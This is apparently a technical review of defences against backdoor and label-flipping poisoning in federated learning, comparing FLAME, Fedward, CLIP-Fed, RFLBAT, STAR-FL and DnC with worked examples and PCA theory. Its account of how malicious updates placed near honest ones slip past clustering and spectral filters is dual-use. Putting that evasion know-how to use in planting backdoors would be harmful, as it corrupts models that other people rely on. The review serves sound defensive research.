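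FLAME stopped the first attack on all three datasets with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.3 percentage points below the 92.2% measured with no attack and no defence. FLAME also did well against the other attacks, although accuracy fell by 5.0 points in one case and 3.7 in another.

For Reddit and IoT traffic, the filter could explain the whole result, because it admitted only honest clients. It can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, because the backdoor success rate was 0% even though more than one in eight admitted clients was malicious. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the 0% rate to the noise.

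They also measured how much noise the server needs with and without the other steps, using IoT traffic and 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. Each cell gives the backdoor success rate, then main-task accuracy, in percent.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise only | Filter and noise | Filter, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 80.5 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.08 | 3.5 / 66.7 | 0 / 66.7 | 0 / 100 |
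| 0.10 | 0 / 54.2 | 0 / 66.1 | 0 / 87.6 |

The best evidence that the filter is useful is that without it, the server needed ten times as much noise, which reduced accuracy to 54.2%. It's unclear why accuracy at the lowest noise level was 80.5% with the filter but 100% without it, or why clipping brought it back to 100%.

The experiment doesn't test the filter with no noise at all, so the filter may have stopped this attack by itself. It also doesn't test clipping and noise without the filter, so it doesn't show how much those two achieve alone. The closest substitute for that second test is an older defence in the paper's comparison, which clips updates and adds noise but doesn't filter. It held the backdoor success rate to 0% on CIFAR-10 and about 14% on Reddit and IoT traffic, with accuracies of 78.9%, 18.9% and 82.3% respectively. FLAME did better on almost every measure, but the filter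 may not explain the whole difference, because the older defence's clipping limit and noise level were probably also less well chosen.

Another comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of density-based clustering, because the clipping and noise differed too. Nguyen and colleagues tested k-means with a fixed clipping limit and a fixed amount of noise on CIFAR-10. The backdoor success rate was 51.9% and accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 0% and 89.9% for FLAME in the same setting. FLAME did better than this crude combination of similar parts, but fixed clipping limits can do a lot of damage by themselves. On IoT traffic, a limit of 0.5 stopped the attack but reduced accuracy to 0%, while a limit of 10 failed to stop the attack when clients poisoned at least 35% of their data.

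### When malicious updates lie close to honest ones

The filter needs a gap between honest and malicious updates. Nguyen and colleagues tested it without one, using IoT traffic and 200 clients, 80 of them malicious. The malicious clients differed in how strongly they trained on the backdoor, so their updates filled the space between the honest group and the most extreme attackers.

| | Backdoor success | Main-task accuracy | Rejected clients that were malicious | Admitted clients that were honest |
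|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 100% | 92.0% | 0% | 33.0% |
| All of FLAME | 0% | 100% | 5.7% | 33.3% |

The filter alone did worse than no filter. It admitted all 80 malicious clients. If a third of the admitted clients were honest, it admitted about 40 honest clients and rejected the other 80, raising the malicious share of the average from 40% to about 67%.

This could happen in the seven-client example if X and Y were closer to the honest clients, with X at a distance of 0.14 from A and no other honest client closer to either of them. X and Y would then join A, B and C before D did. The resulting group of five would be the first with at least four members, so the server would keep it and reject D and E. Attackers would make up two of the five accepted clients, compared with two of the original seven. The server can find a majority even if honest clients are no closer to each other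 than to the attackers, because any chain of short links can form a group. A larger value of $k$ in the first step might break some of these chains, but Nguyen and colleagues report no test of this.

The filter was still almost useless in the full system, since about two thirds of the clients it admitted were malicious. Clipping and noise must therefore have removed the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an update close to the honest ones has less impact, so noise is enough to cancel it. That seems plausible, though the same updates gave the backdoor a 100% success rate when the server only filtered. Clipping and noise might have removed the backdoor even more easily without the filter, because only 40% of the averaged updates would then have been malicious.

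In *More is better (mostly)*, Jing Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) claimed that their backdoor attacks on federated learning for graph-structured data could bypass FLAME. Nguyen and colleagues reply that the experiments implemented only the clustering, leaving out clipping and noise, and that the paper now has a corrected statement. Their reply is a good defence of FLAME as a whole, but they also concede that clustering is not sufficient by itself. FLAME's overall success rate therefore shouldn't count as evidence for density-based filtering in general.

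### Fedward adds a distance limit

Chen and colleagues think FLAME's filter is weak because it constrains only the size of the group. Nothing limits how far apart the members can be, so if the honest clients are widely scattered, the server keeps adding more and more distant clients until it has a majority. Chen and colleagues' own defence, Fedward, adds a limit on distance.

Fedward uses OPTICS, another density-based algorithm. At each step, OPTICS visits the unvisited client closest to any client it has already visited, and it records the distance between them. Like HDBSCAN, it can adjust these distances for density. In the seven-client example, starting from A, the steps are 0.10 to B, 0.12 to C, 0.15 to D, 0.20 to E, 0.60 to X and 0.05 to Y. A run of short steps indicates a group, and a long step indicates a gap. Fedward cuts the sequence wherever a step exceeds a chosen radius, which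 gives nearly the same groups as DBSCAN with that radius. Its main difference from DBSCAN is that it calculates the radius from each round's distances.

To set the radius, the server takes the smallest distances, as many as the minimum group size, and uses their median. The minimum group size is half the number of clients, rounded up, plus one. Suppose the server applies this rule to each client's row of distances in the example, including its distance of 0 to itself, and takes the median over all seven rows. The minimum size is 5 and the radius is 0.16. No client has five clients within 0.16, so there is no group and every client is noise. The published algorithm doesn't cover that case. It should be less common with real updates, where random differences over millions of parameters make distances between honest clients more nearly equal. Still, because of its distance limit, Fedward may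 find no majority, whereas FLAME always finds one, even if it is a bad one.

Before the server compares updates, Fedward also replaces every value in a layer with the layer's largest absolute value, keeping the original sign. A layer with the changes (0.5, −0.01, 0.02) becomes (0.5, −0.5, 0.5), and one with the changes (0.5, 0.01, 0.02) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The Euclidean distance between them grows from 0.02 to 1. Chen and colleagues intend this to expose attackers who make only slight changes. But it also amplifies noise in honest updates, because parameters that barely change can easily end up with either sign. It helps only if malicious clients share a pattern of signs that honest clients don't.

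Another weakness is that, in the published algorithm, each client computes this transformed version itself and sends it along with the ordinary update. The server then clusters the transformed versions and averages the ordinary updates. It would be safer for the server to compute the transformed version from the update, since it has no reason to trust clients to compute it honestly.

In tests with a trigger split among several clients, Fedward's filter let through fewer malicious models than FLAME's. FLAME's filter missed up to 34.5% of the malicious models on Fashion-MNIST and 23.9% on CIFAR-10. Fedward's filter missed none on MNIST, and in one of its weaker settings it missed 14.2% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.6% on CIFAR-10.

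Chen and colleagues also compared the two complete systems. The table gives CIFAR-10 results, in percent, when malicious clients poisoned about 47% of their data. The "non-IID rate" is the paper's setting for how client data differ. It doesn't seem to measure difficulty directly, because the lowest of the three rates gave the worst accuracy.

| Client data | Backdoor success, FLAME | Backdoor success, Fedward | Accuracy, FLAME | Accuracy, Fedward |
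|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 2.6 | 2.2 | 75.1 | 75.3 |
| Non-IID rate 25% | 73.1 | 5.9 | 63.1 | 65.4 |
| Non-IID rate 50% | 11.2 | 4.2 | 68.3 | 68.8 |
| Non-IID rate 75% | 19.7 | 4.4 | 70.3 | 71.5 |

On IID data the two are almost equal. FLAME's 73.1% is much harder to reconcile with its original results, in which the same kind of attack succeeded 3.2% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues' reply doesn't obviously apply, because Chen and colleagues credit FLAME's better results to its combination of clustering, clipping and noise. Perhaps the noise level was too low for this setting. Nguyen and colleagues choose it separately for each application, and the factor by which they multiply the median length is ten times larger for IoT traffic than for images.

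Fedward's lead doesn't show which density rule is better, because Fedward changes the representation, the clustering and the clipping limit all at once, and Chen and colleagues report no test that changes only one of them. They also describe FLAME's minimum group size as $n/2$ instead of $n/2 + 1$. If they tested with that value, it could matter when a round splits evenly, because two groups of exactly half the clients would both be large enough and the server would have to choose between them.

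### Simplifying the input before clustering

Two other defences keep HDBSCAN but give it fewer numbers per client. The distillation defence of Alharbi and colleagues clusters clients by one number, the cosine similarity of each client's model to the global model. Each group HDBSCAN finds is therefore an unbroken range of scores. The filter can remove clients with unusually high or low scores, but it always keeps a malicious client with an ordinary score.

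A second step selects the models closest to the median of the accepted group. This removes borderline clients that the clustering kept, but a malicious client near the median remains and gains influence because fewer models are left. The server then distils the selected models into the global model using separate data, such as an unlabelled public dataset, so any backdoor must also survive distillation.

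Alharbi and colleagues report accuracy above 80% and backdoor success rates below 17% under five attacks across CIFAR-10, EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Some of these attacks are newer than those in FLAME's original tests, so rates below 17% are not necessarily worse than FLAME's 0% to 4%. As with FLAME, the results are for a complete system, so a low success rate could come from the clustering, the selection near the median or the distillation.

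*A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLIP-Fed, which uses PCA to reduce each client's model from millions of parameters to several numbers, its positions along the directions in which the models vary most. It then runs HDBSCAN with a minimum group size of half the clients. Gai and colleagues argue that distances are more reliable after this reduction. They accept that some malicious models will still get through, so the server repairs the global model after averaging, using CLIP (a large model trained on pairs of images and text) and artificial images that the server generates.

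On CIFAR-10, Gai and colleagues measured backdoor success rates of 0.2% to 2.8% for CLIP-Fed across four attacks, compared with 2.5% to 4.2% for FLAME. The difference in accuracy was larger. FLAME's accuracy was 70.8% to 73.2%, which is 4 to 8 percentage points below plain averaging under the same attacks. CLIP-Fed's was 76.7% to 81.8%, higher than plain averaging in three of the four cases. A filter alone is unlikely to raise accuracy above plain averaging, so most of the gain probably comes from the knowledge CLIP brings in from outside the federation.

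FLAME also failed once in these tests. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary backdoor succeeded 38.0% of the time against FLAME, compared with 0.4% against CLIP-Fed. When the trigger was split among clients, the success rate against FLAME was only 0.6%. A low average over several attacks therefore doesn't mean that FLAME is safe against each one.

When Gai and colleagues removed one of the two repair steps at a time, the backdoor success rate on CIFAR-10 was between 3.3% and 7.4%, no better overall than FLAME's. They didn't remove PCA or the filter, so it's unclear whether clustering a few principal components works better than clustering whole models. PCA keeps the directions in which clients differ most, and these may reflect the attack or the different data that honest clients hold.

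## How does PCA make poisoned updates visible?

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which a round's updates vary most and places each client's update along them. If several malicious clients push the model the same way, the difference between their updates and the honest ones can become one of these directions, and a plot of the first two components may then show the malicious clients as a separate group.

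### From a round of updates to a plot

The server first subtracts the round's average update from every client's update, which gives the centred updates $x_i = \Delta_i - \bar{\Delta}$. With $n$ clients, the covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^{\top}$$

A client's position along a direction $u$ of length 1 is the inner product $u \cdot x_i$, and the variance of the clients' positions is $u^{\top} C u$. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance. Each later component is the direction with the largest variance among those perpendicular to all earlier components.

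In the toy round, four honest updates lie near (1.0, 0.2) and a malicious one lies at (−0.2, 1.0). The average of all five is (0.76, 0.36), and the first principal component is (−0.83, 0.56). Measured from the average along this component, the honest clients are at −0.29, −0.15, −0.43 and −0.29, and the malicious client is at 1.15. This one number per client retains 99.9% of the variance.

For a model with a million parameters, $C$ would have a trillion entries, but the server doesn't have to compute it. It can get the same positions from the inner products between centred updates, which fit in a 100 by 100 table when there are 100 clients.

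### Why attackers who act alike create a component

Suppose a share $e$ of the clients is malicious, and each of their updates equals an honest update plus the same shift $d$. Along the direction of $d$, the average moves by $e\lVert d \rVert$. Malicious clients then lie $(1-e)\lVert d \rVert$ above the average and honest clients lie $e\lVert d \rVert$ below it, which adds a variance of

$$e(1-e)^2\lVert d \rVert^2 + (1-e)e^2\lVert d \rVert^2 = e(1-e)\lVert d \rVert^2$$

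In the toy round, $e$ is 0.2 and $\lVert d \rVert^2$ is 2.08, so the shift adds 0.333 to the variance. The total variance along the first component is 0.341, and the remainder comes from differences among the honest clients.

This works only if the malicious clients shift their updates in similar directions. If 20 of 100 clients shift theirs in 20 directions at right angles to each other, the variance along each direction grows by only $0.01 \times 0.99\,\lVert d \rVert^2$, about a sixteenth of the $0.16\,\lVert d \rVert^2$ they would add by all shifting in the same direction.

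### The smallest shift PCA can reveal

Noise also produces directions of high variance, especially when there are far more parameters than clients. Statisticians study this in the spiked covariance model, where all directions have the same variance except a few "spikes", which have more. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found that the largest sample variance changes behaviour abruptly when a spike's variance passes a critical value. *Painleve formulas of the limiting distributions for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* restates this value as $1 + \sqrt{p/n}$ for noise of variance 1, $p$ variables and $n$ samples. Below it, according to *Limits of spiked random matrices I* (2010), the largest sample variance behaves as it would with no spike.

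In the toy model, where every coordinate has independent noise of variance $s^2$, the component is therefore informative only if

$$e(1-e)\lVert d \rVert^2 > s^2\sqrt{p/n}$$

With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a million parameters, the square root is 100. The shift must then be longer than 25$s$. That is better than the 53$s$ needed to detect the shift from one pair of updates, or the 38$s$ needed when comparing one suspect with many honest clients, because PCA combines evidence from all 20 attackers. The advantage disappears when there are few of them:

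| Malicious clients out of 100 | Smallest shift PCA can reveal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100$s$ |
| 5 | 46$s$ |
| 10 | 33$s$ |
| 20 | 25$s$ |
| 50 | 20$s$ |

A lone attacker would have to be so far from the others that a plain distance check would find it first.

When the shift is just above the threshold, malicious and honest clients still overlap in the plot. With 20 attackers and a shift of 30$s$, the correlation between a client's position and whether it is malicious is about 0.7. At 50$s$, the correlation is about 0.97 and the two groups separate clearly.

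These figures depend on strong assumptions. The theory applies in the limit of many clients and many parameters. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché assumed complex Gaussian samples, and *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, by Baik and Silverstein, extended the analysis to real samples that need not be Gaussian. The assumption that honest updates vary equally in every direction is more doubtful in federated learning.

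Suppose half of all clients hold one kind of data and half hold another, and the two groups' updates differ by a vector $g$. This difference adds a variance of $0.25\,\lVert g \rVert^2$ along $g$. With 20% of clients malicious, this exceeds the attack's $0.16\,\lVert d \rVert^2$ when $g$ is more than 0.8 times as long as $d$. The first component then mostly shows the difference between the two kinds of data. Keeping two components might still reveal the attack, but if honest clients differ strongly in two or more such ways, a two-dimensional plot may not show it at all.

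### The original test on flipped labels

Tolpegin and colleagues avoided much of the noise by applying PCA to a small part of the update. When malicious clients relabel one class (the source class) as another, the server examines only the parameters that feed the source class's output neuron. If clients relabel dogs as cats, for example, it examines the parameters that feed the dog neuron.

The update rule for output neurons explains why these parameters are useful. On a picture of a dog, an honest client trains the dog neuron towards 1 and a malicious client trains it towards 0. In one training step, relabelling therefore changes the neuron's weights by

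$$d = -\eta \times (\text{share of dogs}) \times (\text{average activations for dogs})$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If every client has the same share of dogs, this shift is almost identical for all the malicious clients, which is what PCA needs.

The method has four steps:

1. In each round, subtract the global model from each client's local model and keep only the parameters of the suspected source class.
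2. Pool these vectors over many rounds.
3. Standardise them, so that every parameter has mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Apply PCA and plot the first two components.

If the server doesn't know which class is under attack, it repeats the procedure for every class, which means ten plots for CIFAR-10.

Tolpegin and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, with 50 clients, five of which took part in each round. They pooled the updates from rounds 10 to 200, about 950 in total. The source neuron has 128 inputs in the CIFAR-10 network and 1,568 in the Fashion-MNIST network. Malicious and honest updates formed visibly different clusters in the plots for both datasets, whether 2%, 4%, 10% or 20% of clients were malicious.

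The 2% setting should be the hardest for PCA because it has only one malicious client. Pooling updates across rounds helps, since that client takes part in about one round in ten and so contributes roughly 19 updates. In the toy model, the smallest visible shift is then about 4$s$ for CIFAR-10 and 8$s$ for Fashion-MNIST. These estimates are somewhat optimistic because repeated updates from one client share the same training data, so their noise isn't independent.

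Tolpegin and colleagues saw no blurring in their plots when they pooled updates over 190 rounds, even though honest updates change as the model learns. This may be because their algorithm subtracts the global model produced at the end of the round from each client's model, rather than the global model the clients started from. With clients weighted equally, this centres each round's updates on their own average and removes any movement that all the clients share.

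Pooling delays detection. In tests where the attack stopped at round 75, the global model recovered, so excluding an attacker late can still help, as long as it happens before training ends. When at least one malicious client took part in the final round, the share of source-class images the model recognised was 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST, than when none did.

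The plots are good evidence that flipped labels leave a visible trace, but they don't test a filter. The published algorithm ends by plotting the points and has no rule for drawing a boundary between the clusters. Tolpegin and colleagues coloured the points using labels of who was malicious, which a server doesn't have, and they don't report the number of missed attackers or false rejections. They used only IID data and left non-IID data to future work.

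### The same plots on skewed data

*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) has similar plots for IID and non-IID data. They compare three representations: the whole update, the output layer, and only the output neurons of the two classes involved in the relabelling. In each round, 30% of the clients were malicious.

On IID data, all three representations separated the groups for a digit classifier with about 22,000 parameters. For a CIFAR-10 network with about 11 million, the whole update no longer did, but the output layer and the two neurons still worked. Jebreel and colleagues also trained one client twice on CIFAR-10, first honestly and then with relabelled cats, and measured the angle between its two updates:

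| Part of the update | Angle between honest and poisoned versions |
|---|---|
| Whole update | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 69° |
| Neurons of the two relabelled classes | 115° |
| Other output neurons | 18° |

With a Dirichlet parameter of 1, neither the whole CIFAR-10 update nor its output layer gave a clear separation. The two neurons still did, although less sharply than on IID data.

In the most extreme test, each of 100 clients held a single digit class. Ten clients had sevens, and four of them relabelled these as ones. The plot showed a separate cluster for each class, with the four malicious clients right next to the honest clients that held ones. Both groups were training the model to answer "one", so their updates were similar. A server that divided this plot into two groups would mostly sort clients by digit.

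In the formula for the dog neuron, an honest client's update also contains its share of dogs multiplied by their activations, weighted by how wrong the model still is about them. Honest clients with different shares of dogs therefore spread out along almost the same direction as the attack, which may be why skew is such a problem here. As with the output biases, this overlap should shrink during training unless the attack keeps dogs hard to recognise.

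Jebreel and colleagues concluded that one clustering rule doesn't suit every kind of data. Their defence selects the two output neurons that changed most, so nobody has to specify the source class. It divides clients into two groups if the data are IID or mildly skewed, and uses HDBSCAN if each client has one class. The server must therefore find out which case applies, for example by asking clients which classes they hold, but malicious clients could lie.

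### Turning a plot into a decision

RFLBAT, the k-means filter of Wang and colleagues, uses PCA to reduce each client's whole update to two numbers. PCA cannot show which group is honest, because $e(1-e)$, where $e$ is the fraction of clients that are malicious, is the same at 10% as at 90%. RFLBAT therefore assumes that attackers resemble one another more than honest clients do. It computes each client's average cosine similarity to the others in its group, then keeps the group with the lowest median of these averages.

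This rule can work even when most clients are malicious. On IID handwritten digits with 90% of clients malicious, the backdoor success rate was about 0.5%, compared with nearly 100% under each of four older defences. On FEMNIST, with half the clients malicious and between 50 and 1,600 clients per round, the success rate was about 1%.

If the variance argument is right, a more aggressive attack should also be easier to find, and one of the RFLBAT tests supports this. Wang and colleagues repeated their split-trigger attack with the malicious updates multiplied by 100. On FEMNIST, this reduced the backdoor success rate from 4.1% to 2.4% and raised accuracy from 66.1% to 68.6%. In the plot for handwritten digits, the enlarged updates stretched the scale so far that many honest clients appeared as a single point, and k-means kept them together. When the malicious updates were not enlarged, the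 honest clients were scattered and RFLBAT kept only some of them.

Skewed data scatter updates in a similar way. Wang and colleagues varied the Dirichlet parameter from 0.1 to 2 on handwritten digits and got the worst result at 0.1, the most skewed setting. They explain that the updates then form more clusters with fewer clients in each, so the selected cluster leaves out many honest clients.

*STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) also treats the more similar group as suspect, but applies PCA only to the last layer and measures similarity on the two PCA coordinates, whereas RFLBAT measures it on the full updates. After centring, a group with a share $e$ of the clients lies $(1-e)\lVert d \rVert$ from the origin, so the smaller group is farther out. Its points therefore lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, which gives them high cosine similarity even if they are no closer together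 than the larger group's. The rule may therefore often amount to rejecting the smaller group.

STAR-FL also compares each client with its own past updates, and reverses the averaged update for any parameter on which too few clients agree about the sign. With 30% of clients malicious, the whole system gave these results, in percent:

| Client data | Backdoor success, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
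|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 3.6 | 90.0 | 4.1 | 72.6 |
| Dirichlet 1.0 | 9.1 | 88.2 | 10.6 | 56.3 |
| Dirichlet 0.5 | 20.1 | 79.2 | 13.0 | 42.7 |

Tabassum and Wu adapted the method to skewed data by using the gap statistic to choose the number of groups and dropping an outlier check, but protection still weakens as skew increases. Accuracy also falls steeply. They give no results without the defence in these skewed settings, so it's unclear how much of the drop the defence causes.

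They did test the PCA filter alone, on IID data with 10% of clients (two of 20) malicious. The backdoor success rate was 2.0% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.6% on CIFAR-10, with accuracy within half a percentage point of training without an attack. However, only half the clients took part in each round, so many rounds had one malicious client or none, and there were no two malicious updates to compare. The sign rule alone did about as well, at 1.3% and 4.7%. These results are weak evidence about whether PCA can find a coordinated group.

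Other defences change what goes into PCA or how the server clusters the result. *FLGuard* (2024), unrelated to the early version of FLAME with the same name, first passes updates through two small networks trained to produce more useful representations. It reduces each representation to two components, forms two clusters and assumes the larger one is honest. A client has to be in the larger cluster for both representations, which makes it harder for an attacker to avoid detection but means that either representation can cause an honest client to be rejected. FedDMC, as *FedUP* (2025) describes it, follows PCA with a tree-based clustering method meant to reduce the effect of noise, and still relies on an honest majority. EnCAgg also projects updates onto two components.

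### Applying PCA to similarities

*FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) applies PCA to a table of similarities between updates instead of to the updates. The server computes the cosine similarity between every pair of last-layer updates, so each client's row lists how similar its update is to each of the others. PCA then reduces each row to two numbers.

This is closely related to ordinary PCA on last-layer updates that the server has rescaled to the same length. The main difference is that a client's position also depends on its average similarity to all the others. That could help when malicious clients are a small minority, since their average similarity to the rest should be low.

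The server then takes the median position and scores each client by its angle to the median, as seen from the origin. It adds up these scores over the rounds and gives clients in the lowest quarter no weight in the average, even if no client is malicious. The design assumes that at most 20% of clients are malicious.

In plots of skewed CIFAR-10 data with a Dirichlet parameter of 1, the similarity table separated label flippers from honest clients, but PCA on the last layer did not. When four of the 20 clients were malicious, the model trained with the defence misclassified dogs as cats 16.6% of the time, compared with 29.6% for plain averaging. The rate for plain averaging without an attack was 14.9%, so the defence removed most of the attack's effect on this error. However, the defended model still classified only 58.1% of dogs correctly, against 66.7% for plain averaging without an attack.

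It was less successful against backdoors. Even the similarity table didn't separate the clients clearly on skewed CIFAR-10 data, and every defence in the comparison performed poorly. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer point out that a backdoor client labels its ordinary images correctly, which makes much of its update match the updates of honest clients.

### An outside test of RFLBAT

Dao and colleagues tested RFLBAT on FEMNIST in their benchmark. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of malicious clients that RFLBAT rejected, and the second is the percentage of rejected clients that were malicious.

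| Attack | RFLBAT | FLAME | DeepSight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 23.5 / 18.1 | 69.4 / 13.5 | 93.7 / 58.1 |
| Trigger split among clients | 32.2 / 25.9 | 79.4 / 15.3 | 93.7 / 59.8 |
| Unusual images as triggers | 27.5 / 16.3 | 7.0 / 1.4 | 56.7 / 38.0 |
| IBA, an attack with a changing trigger | 0.9 / 0.6 | 1.3 / 0.3 | 31.4 / 7.8 |

RFLBAT missed at least two thirds of the malicious clients in all four tests. It flagged fewer honest clients by mistake, with a false positive rate of 7.7%, compared with 39.3% for FLAME and 25.6% for DeepSight.

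These results are much less encouraging than those of Wang and colleagues, who also used FEMNIST. The two don't directly contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues measured the final model's accuracy and backdoor success rate, not the share of attackers caught.

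## How do spectral filters remove outliers, and what do they guarantee?

With a PCA plot, someone still has to decide which points are malicious. Spectral filters instead score each client by its squared position along the direction of greatest variance, then reject or down-weight the clients with the highest scores. Some of these filters have a mathematical guarantee that limits the error in the average, but it doesn't ensure that they identify the attackers.

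### One pass of DnC

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, proposed divide-and-conquer (DnC), a filter against untargeted poisoning. The server assumes a number of malicious clients $m$ and chooses a multiplier $c$ and a sample size $b$. One pass has five steps:

1. Pick $b$ parameters at random and keep only those entries of each update.
2. Subtract the average of these shortened updates, which gives a vector $x_i$ for each client.
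3. Find the top singular vector $v$ of the table of centred vectors. This is the same as their first principal component.
4. Score each client by $g_i = (x_i \cdot v)^2$.
5. Reject the $c \times m$ clients with the highest scores.

The server can repeat this with new random samples. It then averages the full updates of the clients that survived every pass.

Suppose five clients train a model with four parameters, client X is malicious, and the server correctly assumes one attacker and sets $c = 1$. The first pass happens to sample parameters 1 and 3, and the second samples 2 and 4.

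| Client | Par. 1 | Par. 2 | Par. 3 | Par. 4 | Score, first pass | Score, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| X | −1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

In the first pass the averages are 1 and 2, so the centred vectors are (0, −1), (1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (−2, 2). They vary most along $v = (0.71, -0.71)$. X lies at −2.83 on this axis, which gives it a score of 8, and the server rejects it. In the second pass X does not stand out, but the server must still reject one client, so it rejects D, which is honest but has the highest score. Only A, B and C remain after both passes.

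### What sampling saves and what it can miss

Sampling parameters reduces the memory the server needs. With 100 clients and a million parameters, the updates take up 400 megabytes at four bytes per number, while a sample of 10,000 parameters takes up 4 megabytes. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr sample because they estimate that the memory and time for a singular value decomposition grow with the cube of the number of parameters. This overstates the difficulty, since the server can find the first component from a small table of inner products between clients' updates.

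Sampling also discards evidence. In the toy model with independent noise, if the attackers spread their shift evenly across the parameters, sampling raises the smallest shift that PCA can reveal by a factor of $(p/b)^{1/4}$, where $p$ is the number of parameters. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, this threshold rises from 25$s$ to 79$s$. If the shift affects only 16 of the million parameters, a single sample of 10,000 misses all of them about 85% of the time. Repeated passes would make a miss less likely, but the experiments with DnC used only one.

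### What the assumed number of attackers costs

DnC rejects $c \times m$ clients in every pass, whether or not anyone is attacking. With 100 honest clients, $m = 20$ and $c = 1$, a single pass wrongly rejects 20 of them. Five passes would reject the same 20 if the same clients always had the highest scores, or about 67 in total if the scores were independent from pass to pass. Honest clients with unusual data probably score high in many passes, so they would be rejected more often than other honest clients.

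Assuming too few attackers is also risky. If 30 clients are malicious and the server assumes 20, at least ten of them remain after one pass.

### How DnC performed

In the main tests, the data were IID, and 20% of clients were malicious and knew every honest update. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also designed an attack against DnC in which the attacker knew the algorithm but not which parameters the server would sample. The table shows how many percentage points the most damaging attack took off accuracy. For the older defences, it uses whichever one lost the least accuracy under each attack. Purchase is a set of shopping records, and AlexNet and VGG11 are image networks.

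| Data and network | Accuracy with DnC, no attack | Largest loss, older defences | Largest loss, DnC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 67.6% | 36.8 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 75.5% | 32.5 | 6.3 |
| Purchase | 92.0% | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | 96.2% | 2.5 | 1.9 |

DnC's improvement is large on CIFAR-10, but its size is uncertain on the two easier datasets because the paper's introduction gives different losses for the older defences (11.6 points on Purchase and 4.4 on MNIST). When only ten of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients took part in each round, DnC lost at most 3.4 points with AlexNet and 4.1 with VGG11, compared with 14.0 and 8.7 for the older defences.

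DnC limited the damage even when it failed to remove malicious updates. With AlexNet, it removed the malicious updates of every attack except the one designed against it, which evaded the filter only by keeping its updates close to the average of the honest ones. Several attacks also evaded the filter on MNIST, but they did little harm.

DnC did much worse on FEMNIST, where each client has one person's handwriting. When the attackers knew the honest updates, its accuracy fell from 86.6% to as low as 7.3%, while the trimmed mean, a much simpler rule, kept at least 57.0%. When the attackers didn't know the honest updates, DnC did better than the trimmed mean, with accuracy of at least 73.9% compared with at least 61.5%.

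Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that honest updates on FEMNIST don't point in a single direction. The top component may then mostly reflect differences between writers, so DnC would reject unusual writers and could miss attackers who know what ordinary updates look like. DnC did worse when the updates of randomly chosen clients were mixed before filtering, which should make them more alike. It then lost up to 79.1 points even against attackers who didn't know the honest updates.

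### Why a small top variance limits the damage

DnC borrows its central idea from robust statistics, which studies how to estimate an average when some of the data are corrupt. Suppose a share $e$ of the accepted clients is malicious, and that along some direction their average lies a distance $D$ from the honest average. They move the overall average by $eD$. They also add at least $e(1-e)D^2$ to the variance along that direction, so

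$$(\text{movement of the average})^2 \le \frac{e}{1-e} \times \text{variance}$$

Attackers who make up 20% of the clients must create a variance of at least 4 to move the average by 1. If they make up only 5%, each has to send a more extreme update, and the variance must be at least 19. This holds whatever the attackers send. If the variance is small in every direction, the remaining attackers can't have moved the average far, even if the server doesn't know who they are.

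The same inequality limits the harm from false rejections. If honest updates have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, rejecting a share $r$ of them moves their average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{r/(1-r)}$, so rejecting 20% moves it by at most $\sigma/2$.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, test and analyse a filter that applies this idea directly. The server gives all clients equal weight and finds the direction in which their updates vary most. If the variance there is below a threshold, it stops and returns the weighted average. Otherwise it multiplies each client's weight by

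$$1 - \frac{g_i}{\max_j g_j}$$

and looks for the top direction again. The client with the highest score gets a weight of zero.

In the example, the top variance in the first pass is 2.2. One round of reweighting removes X, reduces B's weight by a quarter, and leaves the other three almost unchanged. The top variance falls to 0.26. If the threshold is 0.5, the server stops there, with an average of (1.47, 1.53) for parameters 1 and 3, compared with the honest average of (1.5, 1.5).

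Unlike DnC, this filter rejects no clients when the variance is normal, and it computes a new direction after every round of reweighting. But the server has to know how much honest updates normally vary.

### What the guarantees cover

DnC's own guarantee is about separating honest updates from malicious ones. It assumes that each group has a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction and that the group means are at least $\sigma\sqrt{6/e}$ apart, where $e$ is the fraction of malicious clients. With 20% malicious clients, that distance is 5.5$\sigma$. Under these assumptions, there is a cutoff on the top component with fewer than 20% of honest updates above it and fewer than 20% of malicious updates below it. In a round of 100 clients, almost 16 honest clients and almost four malicious ones could still be on the wrong side.

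The proof also uses the true top component, which the server could know only with unlimited clients. In the toy model with 100 clients and a million parameters, a shift of 10$s$ meets the condition, but PCA can't reveal a shift below 25$s$. Attackers also don't have to keep the variance of their own updates within the limit.

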